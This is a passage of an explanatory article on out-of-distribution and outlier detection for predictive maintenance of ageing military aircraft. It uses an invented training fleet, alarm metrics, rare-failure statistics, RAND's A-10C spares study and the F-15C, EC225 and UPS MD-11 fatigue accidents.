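# Detecting outliers and out-of-distribution cases in industrial machine learning, with the maintenance of old military aircraft as the main example

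## What out-of-distribution detection does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model learned from. The model finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones. This works when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, in roughly the same proportions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this condition the closed-world assumption. The assumption often fails for industrial machinery. Parts wear in unrecorded ways, operators put equipment to new uses, and technicians fit replacement sensors that read differently from the old ones. The model will usually still return an answer, which may look no different from a good one.

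In industry, detecting outliers and out-of-distribution cases matters most for predictive maintenance, which means repairing or replacing parts when data suggest they will soon fail. Old military aircraft are a hard case because decades of repair and modification have changed them and records of serious failures are scarce.

### One flight record, from sensor to mechanic

The worked examples use an invented fleet of 60 training aircraft, about 40 years old. Each flies 250 times a year, for a total of 15,000 flights a year. Every aircraft carries a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), on-board equipment that records vibration, loads and other signs of wear. For each flight, the HUMS stores 40 health indicators, which are numbers that engineers compute from sensor data and expect to change as a part deteriorates.

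During a flight, a vibration sensor on the engine casing turns the casing's movement into a voltage, which the HUMS samples thousands of times a second. From a short stretch of this signal, the HUMS computes how strongly the engine vibrates at the main shaft's rotation frequency. An unbalanced shaft shakes the engine once per turn, so the vibration level rises as the balance gets worse. Healthy engines in this fleet might give between 2 and 6 millimetres per second, depending on power. This vibration level is one of the 40 indicators. The HUMS stores the indicators together with the operating condition, which is the load, speed, weather and type of flight under which it took the reading.

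After landing, a technician downloads the record. (Airliners can send data sooner. *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation* (2015) describes engine measurements that reach ground stations by satellite.) Two programs then process the 40 numbers. A detector compares them with the reference data, the records that engineers take to represent normal operation, and gives the flight an abnormality score. A classifier, which the engineers trained on past flights with known outcomes, puts the flight into one of three classes: healthy, worn bearing or unbalanced shaft. If the score passes an alarm threshold or the classifier outputs a fault, an engineer looks at the aircraft's recent history and decides whether to ask for an inspection. During an inspection, the mechanic checks the sensor and its cable as well as the engine, because a loose connector can produce a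 strange record on a sound aircraft.

### Outliers, anomalies, novelties and OOD inputs

The training distribution is the range of inputs in the data a model learned from and how often those inputs occur, both separately and in combination. For example, the data may include many engines vibrating at 5 mm/s at full power and many engines idling, but none vibrating at 5 mm/s while idling.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the idea of an unusual case into one line. Let x be a record, here the list of 40 indicators, and let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal records at that point. The unusual records are then the set

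A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is a threshold low enough that normal records seldom fall below it. Nobody knows p⁺ for a real fleet, so engineers have to estimate it from reference data. And a low density shows only that a record is rare, without giving the cause.

Some researchers use four terms to distinguish the possible causes, but *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) warns that others use all four interchangeably.

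An outlier is a data point far from most others, whether or not the process behind it has changed. Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, a guide written for the US Army, gave two explanations for such a point. It may be an extreme case of ordinary random variation, in which case the analyst should keep it, or it may come from a mistake in procedure or recording, in which case it probably belongs to a different process. In the invented fleet, one aircraft takes off with full fuel on the hottest afternoon of the year, and its exhaust temperature is the highest in the reference data. The engine is sound, so the reading is rare but normal. If an engineer deleted it, a similar reading on the next hot afternoon would look like a fault.

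Ruff and colleagues describe a stricter usage in which an anomaly comes from a process other than the normal one, such as a worn bearing that pushes vibration to 9 mm/s. A novelty comes from a new region of normal behaviour that is changing over time. If the workshop fits engine mounts of a new design and vibration then settles at 7 mm/s on every aircraft that has them, nothing is wrong with the aircraft, but the reference data are out of date. In their example, a dog among cats is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because, they argue, the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

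An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one produced by a process that the training data do not represent. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the particular model's training data, not on the health of the aircraft. If a technician fits a sensor that reports in inches per second, a harmless 4 mm/s reaches the classifier as 0.16, which is OOD because no working engine in the training data gave such a reading. The flights with new engine mounts are also OOD for any model trained before the change. The worn bearing is not OOD if the training data include worn bearings, and the hot afternoon is not OOD because the same normal process produced it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the general point that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution.

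Some faulty records look ordinary. If an engine vibrates at 5 mm/s while idling, when a sound one would vibrate at 2, the reading is still within the fleet's overall range of 2 to 6. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, and a detector that ignores engine power will miss it. Data-handling errors can also produce ordinary-looking records. If a sensor reports an oil temperature of 40 °C as 104 °F and the software reads it as 104 °C, the result resembles an engine under heavy load. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) call such a point an inlier, meaning erroneous data inside the permitted region, where it is hard to find. They wrote with future aviation standards in mind, and they also use "novelty" differently from computer scientists, to mean a point that fits the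 written description of a model's operating range only because the description left out a parameter.

### Two jobs for the same methods

Engineers use out-of-distribution detection to decide whether a monitored machine is behaving abnormally (fault detection) and whether a trained model can be relied on for the input it has just received (the input check).

Out-of-distribution detection can work the same way as fault detection, by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) applied a standard outlier detector, the isolation forest, to the class probabilities from image classifiers. It detected out-of-distribution images without the classifiers being retrained. The reference data should represent healthy aircraft for fault detection, but everything the model learned from, including faults,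 for out-of-distribution detection.

| Flight record | Is the aircraft abnormal? | Do the classifier's training data represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exhaust temperature of the year, sound engine | No | Yes, thinly |
| Worn bearing, like earlier labelled cases | Yes | Yes |
| Sound engine, new sensor reporting in inches per second | No | No |
| Cracked gear tooth, a fault absent from the training data | Yes | No |

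The worn bearing needs an inspection, and the classifier is the right tool for identifying the fault. An input check built only on data from healthy flights would reject the record and withhold the classifier's answer in the situation the engineers built the classifier for. In the new sensor's case, the engine needs no attention, but nobody should use the classifier's output until someone has converted the units.

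The cracked gear tooth is the dangerous case. The classifier must choose one of its three classes, perhaps "unbalanced shaft", and may give it a high probability, but that probability is poor evidence that the label is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Li and colleagues explain how this can happen using a classifier of cats and dogs, which learns only the features that separate the two. A picture of an airplane may happen to contain some of those features. A mechanic who trusted the label on the gear-tooth flight would balance the shaft and return the aircraft to service with a cracked gear tooth.

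A classifier can still give a wrong answer for an input that passes the input check. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat misclassified inputs and OOD inputs as separate problems. For example, the training data represent bearings in the first stage of wear, yet the classifier may well label one "healthy". It can also assign similar probabilities to two classes for a half-worn bearing, even though the training data contain similar records. Li and colleagues criticise methods that treat this kind of uncertainty as a sign of an OOD input.

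In aviation, the input check also matters for regulation. *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, assumes that guarantees about a model's performance hold only if the design data and the data met in operation come from the same operational space. It adds that tests of this condition are statistical, so they can provide evidence for or against it but not a definite yes or no.

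### A new operating condition or a new kind of fault

A distribution shift is a difference between the data seen in use and the training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish two types. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the set of correct labels stays the same. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes and P(X) changes with it.

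If part of the fleet moves to a hot airfield high above sea level, engines run hotter and many indicators drift, but every flight still belongs to one of the classifier's three classes. This is a covariate shift. The first cracked gear tooth is a semantic shift, because none of the three classes is correct for that flight.

The two call for different responses. After the move, the classifier should ideally keep working, and a detector that rejected every flight from the new airfield would be of little use. With the gear tooth, the only good outcome is for the system to withhold the classifier's answer. Most research on OOD detection therefore concentrates on new classes, and Yang and colleagues describe the detection of covariate shift as controversial. They suggest counting an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it, or if the model's owners do not want it to. For high-risk work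 such as medical imaging, they accept a stricter rule, under which the model answers only for inputs that match its training distribution. There is a good case for applying the stricter rule to aircraft maintenance, at least until engineers have checked the model's answers under the new conditions.

Kaakai and colleagues use a take-off example to show how a healthy flight can fall outside a model's range. The specification for the machine-learning component covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off from an airfield below sea level is then OOD for the model, but the component that contains it must still handle the flight. Heavy cargo aircraft can also exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the designers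 meant to include them, the specification's speed limit is too low.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose that 50 of the fleet's 15,000 flights in a year take place with a developing fault, and that a detector gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal flights | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal flights | 299 | 14,651 | 14,950 |
| All flights | 339 | 14,661 | 15,000 |

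The detection rate is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, here 40/50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, here 299/14,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are abnormal, here 40/339, or about 12%. So roughly seven out of eight alarms send a mechanic to a sound aircraft, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. With 500 abnormal flights instead of 50, and the same two rates, the detector would flag 400 abnormal flights and 290 normal ones, and precision would rise to 58%. Accuracy, the share of all flights that the detector gets right, is misleading here. With 50 abnormal flights, this detector scores 97.9%, but a device that never raised an alarm would score 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not compare detectors by accuracy for this reason.

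All these figures are for a single alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more faults but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random abnormal case scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two abnormal flights score 4 and 9, and three normal flights score 1, 2 and 5, the abnormal flight scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC doesn't reflect how rare faults are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have the poor precision shown in the table.

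Many papers on OOD detection count normal cases as positive, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepted as normal. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports reducing the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, with 95% of normal images accepted. In maintenance terms, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate rises from 65.3% to 95.7%.

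### Where the ideas came from

Statisticians studied the problem first. Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the 19th century, and in 1950 Grubbs, in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, worked out exact probabilities for tests of whether the largest or smallest value in a sample is too extreme to be chance. In the 1990s engineers and medical researchers took up the problem as novelty detection. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled the normal states of a system and used departures from them to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Nairac, Townsend and colleagues (1999), a team from Oxford and Rolls-Royce, did the same for jet-engine vibration with a model trained only on normal engines; they had few such engines and worried that the model fitted them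 too closely. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* described an equally early form of the input check, linking the novelty of an input to the reliability of a network's output, and tried the idea on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Deep learning researchers came to the question late, with Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper. It showed that a network's highest class probability, though misleading at face value, still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. On the digits and random noise, the method gave an AUROC of 0.90. Many refinements followed. Li and colleagues now argue that no refinement can fix a flaw in this whole line of work, which is that a classifier trained only to separate known classes need not learn what distinguishes unknown ones. They concede, however, that the simple 2016 method remains highly competitive on the standard tests.

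## Why rare failures matter in old aircraft

A classifier cannot correctly label a cracked gear tooth if no aircraft in its training data had one. Every fleet has this problem, but it gets worse with age. Old aircraft develop kinds of damage that younger ones never show, and years of repairs make each airframe less like the others, so one aircraft's records become weaker evidence about another.

### The age of the US Air Force fleet

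Over the three decades to 2024, the average age of a US Air Force aircraft rose from 17 to nearly 32 years, and the share of aircraft available to fly fell from 73% to 54%. Gen. David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, presented these figures in March 2025. Experts consider age a major cause of the decline, according to Military Times' *USAF must focus maintainers on key planes as readiness suffers* (2025).

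Lt. Gen. Linda Hurry, who commands Air Force Materiel Command, gave newer figures at the Air, Space and Cyber Conference in September 2026. She said that around 53% of the fleet is over 30 years old and 55% has passed its "useful" service life, according to Military Times' *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say* (2026). Two months earlier, Under Secretary Matt Lohmeier had said that more than 60% of the fleet was over 30 and nearly half was over 40, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force Under Secretary Addresses Life Cycle Industry Days* (2026). The two officials may have counted different sets of aircraft, but on either figure most of the fleet is over 30, so the invented fleet, at about 40 years old, would not be unusual.

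Some types will get much older. The Air Force wants to fly the B-52 bomber through the 2050s. It plans to add AI-enabled maintenance to the aircraft within a year, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Maj. Gen. Gerald Donohue of Air Mobility Command expects technicians to maintain airframes more than 70 years old for decades to come (Military Times, *Tanker fleet modernization will continue for decades, US Air Force officials say*, 2026).

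### How age produces cases that no record contains

When the average aircraft was still about 25 years old, Gen. Donald Hoffman, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, said that aircraft were entering depots with more and more problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that many of these problems were new to the technicians because nobody had kept aircraft in service for so long. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Sustaining Air Force Aging Aircraft into the 21st Century* points out that an aircraft can exceed its design life in years, flying hours or both. Age in years causes different damage from age in flying hours.

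Flying causes fatigue. Each flight loads and unloads the structure, and a small crack grows a little with every cycle. Engineers commonly describe the growth with the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa).

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle, and Y depends on the shape of the part. C and m are constants for the material, and m is often close to 3 for metals. Because a also appears on the right-hand side, a longer crack grows faster. A crack is therefore short and hard to find for most of its life, then lengthens quickly. A fleet can fly for decades with such cracks and have no broken parts on record.

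Corrosion depends more on time and surroundings than on flying. It thins the metal and leaves pits where fatigue cracks can start. Two aircraft in the invented fleet may each have made 10,000 flights, but one that has stood beside the sea for 20 years may be in far worse condition. Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked with its HUMS switched off, so the flight records can miss the period when the damage occurred.

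Repairs also make aircraft differ from one another. A technician who finds a crack in the skin may rivet a patch over it. The patch is stiffer than the metal around it, so it draws load towards its edges, where the next crack may start, and it can change how that part of the aircraft vibrates. If 20 repairs are possible and each is either present or absent, there are more than a million combinations. The fleet has only 60 aircraft, so most have a combination that no other aircraft shares. One aircraft may have vibrated at 3 mm/s in cruise ever since a repair, while another has always vibrated at 5 mm/s. If the first aircraft's vibration rises to 5 mm/s, something has probably changed, even though that value is ordinary for the fleet.

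Spare parts change too, because the original makers stop producing them. Hoffman said the Air Force often received no bids when it tried to buy parts. Hurry now wants five companies making each critical part instead of one, which would ease shortages but put more variants of the same part into service. Quality can vary as well. Military Times quotes Air Force Secretary Troy Meink complaining about parts that last 100 hours when they should last 400.

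A substitute part can disable a health indicator without anyone noticing. When a ball bearing's outer ring is damaged, each passing ball strikes the damaged spot, and the bearing vibrates at a frequency of

f = (N/2)(1 − d/D) × shaft speed,

where N is now the number of balls, d is their diameter and D is the diameter of the circle on which their centres lie. (The formula assumes that the balls press straight outwards.) With nine balls and d/D = 0.2, the frequency is 3.6 times the shaft speed, and engineers set the indicator to measure vibration there. If a technician later fits a bearing from another maker with 11 smaller balls and d/D = 0.16, damage will appear at about 4.6 times the shaft speed. The indicator stays low while the new bearing wears out.

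A change of mission alters the loads on an aircraft. Suppose the invented fleet moves from navigation training to aerobatics and the stress range rises by 20%. With m = 3, cracks grow about 1.7 (1.2³) times as fast. A crack that would have taken 3,000 flights to reach a dangerous length now takes about 1,740, or about seven years instead of 12 at 250 flights a year. Inspection intervals set for navigation training may therefore be too long.

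### What a record without failures proves

Suppose the invented fleet has records of 150,000 flights over ten years, and no wing fitting has ever broken. This shows that breakages are rare, but they could still be too frequent for the aircraft to be safe.

Let p be the chance that a fitting breaks on any one flight. If flights are independent and p is constant, the chance of n flights without a breakage is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

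(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 150,000 flights, the limit is 3/150,000, or one breakage in 50,000 flights. At 15,000 flights a year, that is roughly one every three years. A fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of going ten years without a breakage, so the clean record rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence.

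The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but no one can tell from the records. Lowering the limit to one in a million flights would require 3 million flights without a breakage, which would take the fleet 200 years. Even if the rate were as high as 0.3 breakages a year, collecting ten examples to train a classifier would take about 33 years.

Age undermines both assumptions behind the rule. First, p is not constant if cracks need time to grow. Each aircraft has made about 10,000 flights, and the records cover the last 2,500. If a fitting can break only after 9,500 flights, only the last 500 flights of each aircraft are relevant, or 30,000 for the whole fleet, and the limit rises to one breakage in 10,000 flights, or 1.5 a year. If a fitting can break only after 10,500 flights, the records contain no evidence about how often it will break.

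Second, pooling the flights treats the 60 aircraft as interchangeable. If repairs have made one airframe so unusual that engineers must judge it on its own record, they have only 2,500 flights to go on, and the limit for that aircraft alone is 0.3 breakages a year. Conversely, if many aircraft share a defect, failures may arrive close together after years without any.

### RAND's study of A-10C spare parts

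Raming, Sedgwick and colleagues recount that the A-10 attack aircraft fleet was nearing its safe life of 6,000 flying hours by 1997, and that in 2002 an Air Force investigation declared the programme for managing its structural condition "broken". Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study by the research organisation RAND, used the A-10C version to test whether machine learning could predict which parts would fail. They wanted to decide which spares to pack. Finding a fault in a particular aircraft is a different task, but rare failures make both difficult.

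A deploying US Air Force unit takes a package of spare parts intended to last 30 days. The parts are selected by the aircraft sustainability model, software that dates from the 1970s. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a summary of the RAND study, the software predicts how many of each part will fail at a base within 30 days and compares this with the stock on the shelf to estimate the shortfall. It then calculates how many aircraft the missing parts would ground, and ranks possible purchases by how much each would improve availability.

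For the first step, the software assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution. If a part fails λ times a month on average, the chance of exactly k failures in a month is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!.

Suppose that a pump fails twice a month on average (λ = 2). Four spares will then be enough in about 95% of months. If the pumps have aged and now fail four times a month, the formula still works with λ = 4, but the same four spares will be enough in only 63% of months.

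RAND trained several machine-learning models on historical A-10C data and compared their predictions with those of the Air Force's software. The existing process predicted failures poorly for many parts. The AI model did better and was therefore much more cost-effective, although RAND concluded that the benefit has to be judged case by case. RAND also found that updating the existing process with data brought it quite close to the AI model. Much of the advantage seems to have come from using the records at all, so an organisation with old failure rates in its software should probably update those before buying anything more elaborate.

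The records were hard to extract because the Air Force built its maintenance databases to manage maintenance. Zhang and colleagues describe a manual process of scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, followed by considerable cleaning. They judged AI practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force automates this work. They also advised against using AI to allocate parts among depots and bases, because dividing the failures among so many places would leave too few in each for an algorithm to learn from. Training a separate model for every airframe would also leave too few failures for each model.

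RAND's main reservation is that the AI could not estimate truly rare events. If a part fails once in ten years, a model that always predicts zero failures is right in 119 months out of 120. Training that rewards accuracy will therefore favour that model, and the unit will have no spare in the month when it needs one. Re-estimating λ does not help if the part has never failed, because the estimate is then zero. For such parts, RAND suggests penalising the model more for predicting too few failures than too many, falling back on a Poisson distribution to overpredict, or using survival analysis, which predicts the time until a part fails. The first two remedies reduce the risk of a shortage by stocking extra spares, but none of the three provides the missing failure data.

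War makes the shortage worse. The study could not establish whether spares packages chosen from peacetime data would be adequate in wartime, when rare failures may become more common. Regular retraining would let a model adapt, but it needs wartime records, which exist only after units have deployed with spares chosen using the peacetime model.

### Three accidents and the data recorded before them

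A detector can find an unfamiliar fault only if the fault leaves some trace in the data. Three fatigue failures, in a fighter, a helicopter and a cargo jet, show how often faults leave no such trace.

#### The F-15C, 2007

On 2 November 2007, an F-15C of the Missouri Air National Guard broke apart in flight. The pilot survived with injuries. Air Combat Command's official summary of the investigation, *F-15 accident report released* (2008), traces the accident to the upper right longeron, which did not meet blueprint specifications and developed fatigue cracks that grew under the normal stresses of service. This longeron was one of four long structural beams that helped hold the cockpit to the main fuselage. FlightGlobal reports that the metal was thinner than the blueprint required where the crack formed. According to Buzanowski, in *Air Force leaders discuss F-15 accident, future*, the longeron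 gave way in a 7G turn, and the other three then failed. It had lasted 27 years, according to CBS News.

A detector using engine data would have missed the crack, because a crack in the forward fuselage does not change how the engines run. A record of flight loads would have shown the kind of hard turn that F-15s were built to make. The most promising signal would have been strain measured on the longerons themselves. As one longeron weakens, the other three carry more of the load, so the pattern of strain across the four should shift. But to fit gauges in the right place, someone would have had to suspect that longeron years earlier.

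Even with gauges, comparing one aircraft with the rest might have been misleading. FlightGlobal reported that inspectors found cracked longerons in nine more F-15Cs and manufacturing defects in another 182 F-15A to D aircraft. CBS News put the number with the bad part at 160. Reference data from this fleet would have included many thin longerons as normal examples. Comparing an aircraft with its own past could have revealed a growing crack, but not the original defect, which was present from the first flight.

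Inspectors found the other defective beams through deliberate searches. Air Combat Command's *F-15 A-D models ordered to stand down for additional inspections* (2007) announced the second fleet-wide inspection in a month, after investigators had learned more about the cause. Wicke's *F-15s undergo further extensive technical inspections* (2007) describes slow, methodical work in which inspectors kept finding cracks.

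#### The EC225, 2016

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus EC225 helicopter came off without warning near Turøy, Norway, and all 13 people on board died. Unlike the F-15's longeron, the part that failed was inside a gearbox that had warning systems. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (2018) attributes the accident to a fatigue fracture in one of the gearbox's second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear as they turn. The crack began at a microscopic surface pit and grew beneath the surface until the gear failed.

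One common warning system for gearboxes is a magnetic plug in the oil that collects steel flakes from damaged surfaces. It works well if the damage sheds metal, but the crack in this gear could lengthen without shedding much, because it ran into the metal at a shallow angle and then turned towards the base of the teeth (Aerossurance, *Super Puma Epicyclic Gear Health Monitoring Background*). Vibration monitoring can also miss such a crack. A sensor on the casing picks up the eight planet gears together with the rest of the gearbox, and a crack inside one of them may alter the combined signal very little before the gear breaks.

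In its preliminary notice *The Helicopter Accident at Turøy* (2016), Accident Investigation Board Norway judged that the fracture had spread in a way that neither the mandatory nor the supplementary warning systems were likely to detect. This finding covers only the systems in use, so another analysis of the raw signals might have detected the fracture. But it suggests that lowering the alarm threshold would mostly have added false alarms, and a better detector would probably have needed a different measurement.

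The fault was rare but not entirely new. AIN (2016) reported "clear similarities" with the gear from a related Super Puma helicopter that crashed in 2009, when magnetic sensors were already used to detect flaking caused by a crack. One earlier accident gives engineers a reason to redesign a part or inspect it more often, but a classifier gets only a single example from it, for a different model of helicopter, with no indication of which symptoms will recur.

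#### The UPS MD-11, 2025

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS cargo jet and the pylon holding it tore away from the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, including the three pilots. The MD-11 was 34 years old and had flown 92,992 hours, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*.

Aviation Week reports that the sequence began in a bearing at the rear of the pylon. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, sat inside two metal lugs and broke in two. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around the race's whole circumference, at the edge of a design groove. The cracks covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest had snapped under load. Investigators told a hearing in May 2026 that the lugs also showed fatigue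 cracking and overstress (Skores, 2026, *NTSB probes why a UPS jet lost an engine and crashed*).

In the NTSB's preliminary review, the flight data recorder showed the aircraft and its engines performing normally until about 20 seconds before the recording ended, when the data from the left engine became unreliable. A detector monitoring those data would have raised its first alarm when the engine was already coming off, because the recorder measured only engine and aircraft performance, and the cracking bearing race apparently affected neither until the mount gave way.

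The maintenance history contained the evidence. In 2011 Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's original manufacturer, sent operators a letter about four earlier failures of the same type of bearing race on three aircraft. A mechanic could see such a failure because the broken halves slid out beyond the lugs. Boeing recommended a new bearing without the groove when an old one needed replacing, but did not forbid fitting another of the old type. It also wrote that a failed race would not endanger the flight.

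According to documents released in July 2026, UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have found the problem, and it told investigators this was because of Boeing's assurance. Boeing has since acknowledged that it misjudged the risk (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). The mount was last examined closely in October 2021, and the next detailed inspection was about 7,000 take-offs and landings away (WSOC-TV, 2026, *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky*). At the aircraft's average of about 620 flights a year, that would have taken 11 years.

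Boeing based its assurance on a review of the failure. The record alone could not have supported it, because four broken races without a crash are very weak evidence of safety. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few cases, but the exact equation, (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, gives p = 0.53, so the record was compatible with a chance of up to 53% that the next broken race would bring down an aircraft. Broken or displaced races were also not especially rare. *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) reports that UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s after the crash and found the race moving out of place on three.

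## Choosing the data that define normal

The evidence about the MD-11's bearing races was in its maintenance history, not its flight data. Engineers also need maintenance history to tell on which past flights an aircraft was healthy. To build reference data for an old fleet, they have to combine this history with sensor records and decide which flights to leave out and which aircraft and conditions to compare.

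### Turning fleet records into reference data

The invented fleet produces 15,000 flight records a year, filed by aircraft. Its maintenance logs give the dates of faults and repairs, and its part registers show which engine, gearbox and sensors each aircraft carried. Engineers first match these records by aircraft and date, then by part serial number, because parts move between aircraft. If engine 17 flew on aircraft 12 until 4 March and on aircraft 31 from 9 March, its vibration history is split between the two aircraft's files, while wing strain history stays with the airframe. An error as small as a misread date can corrupt a part's history. If a technician writes the removal date as 4/3 and the software reads it as 3 April, the software assigns engine 17 a month of flights that its replacement made.

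Next, engineers exclude the flights before known failures. The log shows when a mechanic found a fault, which may be long after it began. Suppose the fleet's 50 abnormal flights a year come from five faults, each present for ten flights before anyone noticed. The engineers don't know how long each fault was present, so they exclude the last 50 flights before each discovery, or about ten weeks of flying. This removes 250 flights, 200 of them healthy, but that is less than 2% of the year's records. When faults are rare, a long window discards little of the data, and slow wear may need an even longer one. The engineers also need to check why each part was removed, because technicians sometimes take a sound part off one aircraft to get another flying. The flights before such a swap belong in the reference data.

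Maintenance records should show sensor changes and overhauls, so that engineers can compare the readings before and after. Even routine work can shift the readings. Dervilis (2013), in *A machine learning approach to Structural Health Monitoring*, analysed vibration measurements from the wing of a Piper Tomahawk, a light aircraft, mounted in a laboratory. Between runs, the experimenters removed and refitted inspection panels, each held by eight screws. The readings from the intact wing then varied so much that some scored as more abnormal than readings with a panel missing or sawn through. An engineer who had used only the first run to define normal could have mistaken a refitted panel for damage.

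Finally, engineers group the flights by operating condition, so that they compare an idling engine only with other idling engines. Finer groups make each comparison fairer but leave less data for it. For example, three power settings, three altitude bands and four types of flight make 36 groups. The fleet has an average of 417 flights a year in each group, but a single aircraft has only seven.

### The records of a jet trainer fleet

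Baldo (2026) worked through these problems on a fleet in service for *An Industrial PHM Framework Aimed at Condition-Based Maintenance and Fleet Management*, a doctoral thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo. Baldo studied the hydraulic actuators that move the horizontal tail of an advanced jet trainer. The records covered 22 aircraft, more than ten years and over 25,000 flight hours. Finding and collecting them took more than half of the three-year project.

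| Record | Form | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| HUMS load files | One text file per flight, in a folder for each aircraft | 256 measured or calculated parameters |
| Equipment registers | Handwritten pages stored as PDFs | Which actuator was on which aircraft, and when |
| Unscheduled removals | Entries scattered over several documents | Date, operating hours and sometimes a fault code |
| Scheduled maintenance | PDF and Excel files | Dates of planned work |

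Baldo transcribed the registers by hand because software could not read the handwriting reliably. Baldo then converted every date to one format, used the serial numbers to extract each actuator's flights from the aircraft folders, and put them in date order. The resulting timeline for each actuator showed where a source had gaps or contradicted another.

The joined records still contained almost nothing about the actuators. They included the position of the tail but no hydraulic pressures. The trainer's designers had chosen the recording method in the 1990s to track structural fatigue. The HUMS saved a point only when one of a chosen set of signals had changed enough, which left gaps of up to several minutes. A plain average of such points gives more weight to manoeuvres than to steady flight. Most samples came at fewer than five a second. A fighter's motion can repeat four times a second,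 and a recorder needs more than eight evenly spaced samples a second to follow it. Actuators move about ten times faster. Baldo plotted actuator speed against force for flights early and late in one unit's life and found no consistent sign of deterioration.

Baldo therefore could not describe how a healthy actuator behaves, and measured use instead. For each flight, the program calculated four statistics for each of 54 parameters, such as the average load on the tail, and multiplied them by the flight's duration. It added these up over each actuator's life to get 216 running totals. Baldo kept the five totals that grew by the most regular amounts between unscheduled removals, and forecast when each actuator would reach the levels at which earlier ones had been removed. These totals measure how heavily an actuator has been used, so two actuators with the same flying history would have the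 same totals even if one had a leaking seal.

The method gives maintenance planners a rough time horizon. In 12 test predictions of remaining life, the average forecast stayed within the acceptance band, typically 20% either side of the true value, and most forecasts were too early. However, the test left out removals with no recorded cause and those that Baldo considered unpredictable, so the method would probably do worse across all removals. It also could not distinguish one fault from another. No actuator had more than three unscheduled removals, and the registers often lacked a usable reason for them.

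Baldo's conclusion that an aircraft's flight hours have no association with its number of removals is too strong. The correlation was 0.31, but with only 22 aircraft, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate association could easily have gone undetected.

The records did not include the type of mission either. To simulate future use, Baldo used a program to sort more than 3,000 flights from four aircraft into 100 groups by the shape of their altitude curves. The groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 1 means clear separation and 0 means none. The program also stretched or compressed every flight to 1,000 points, so a short flight and a long one with the same profile looked alike. A fleet that wants to group flights by operating condition would do better to record the mission type when each flight takes place.

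### One baseline for the fleet or one for each aircraft

A baseline is a numerical description of normal, such as the average and spread of each indicator in the reference data. Engineers can compute one for the whole fleet, one for each aircraft, or a mixture of the two.

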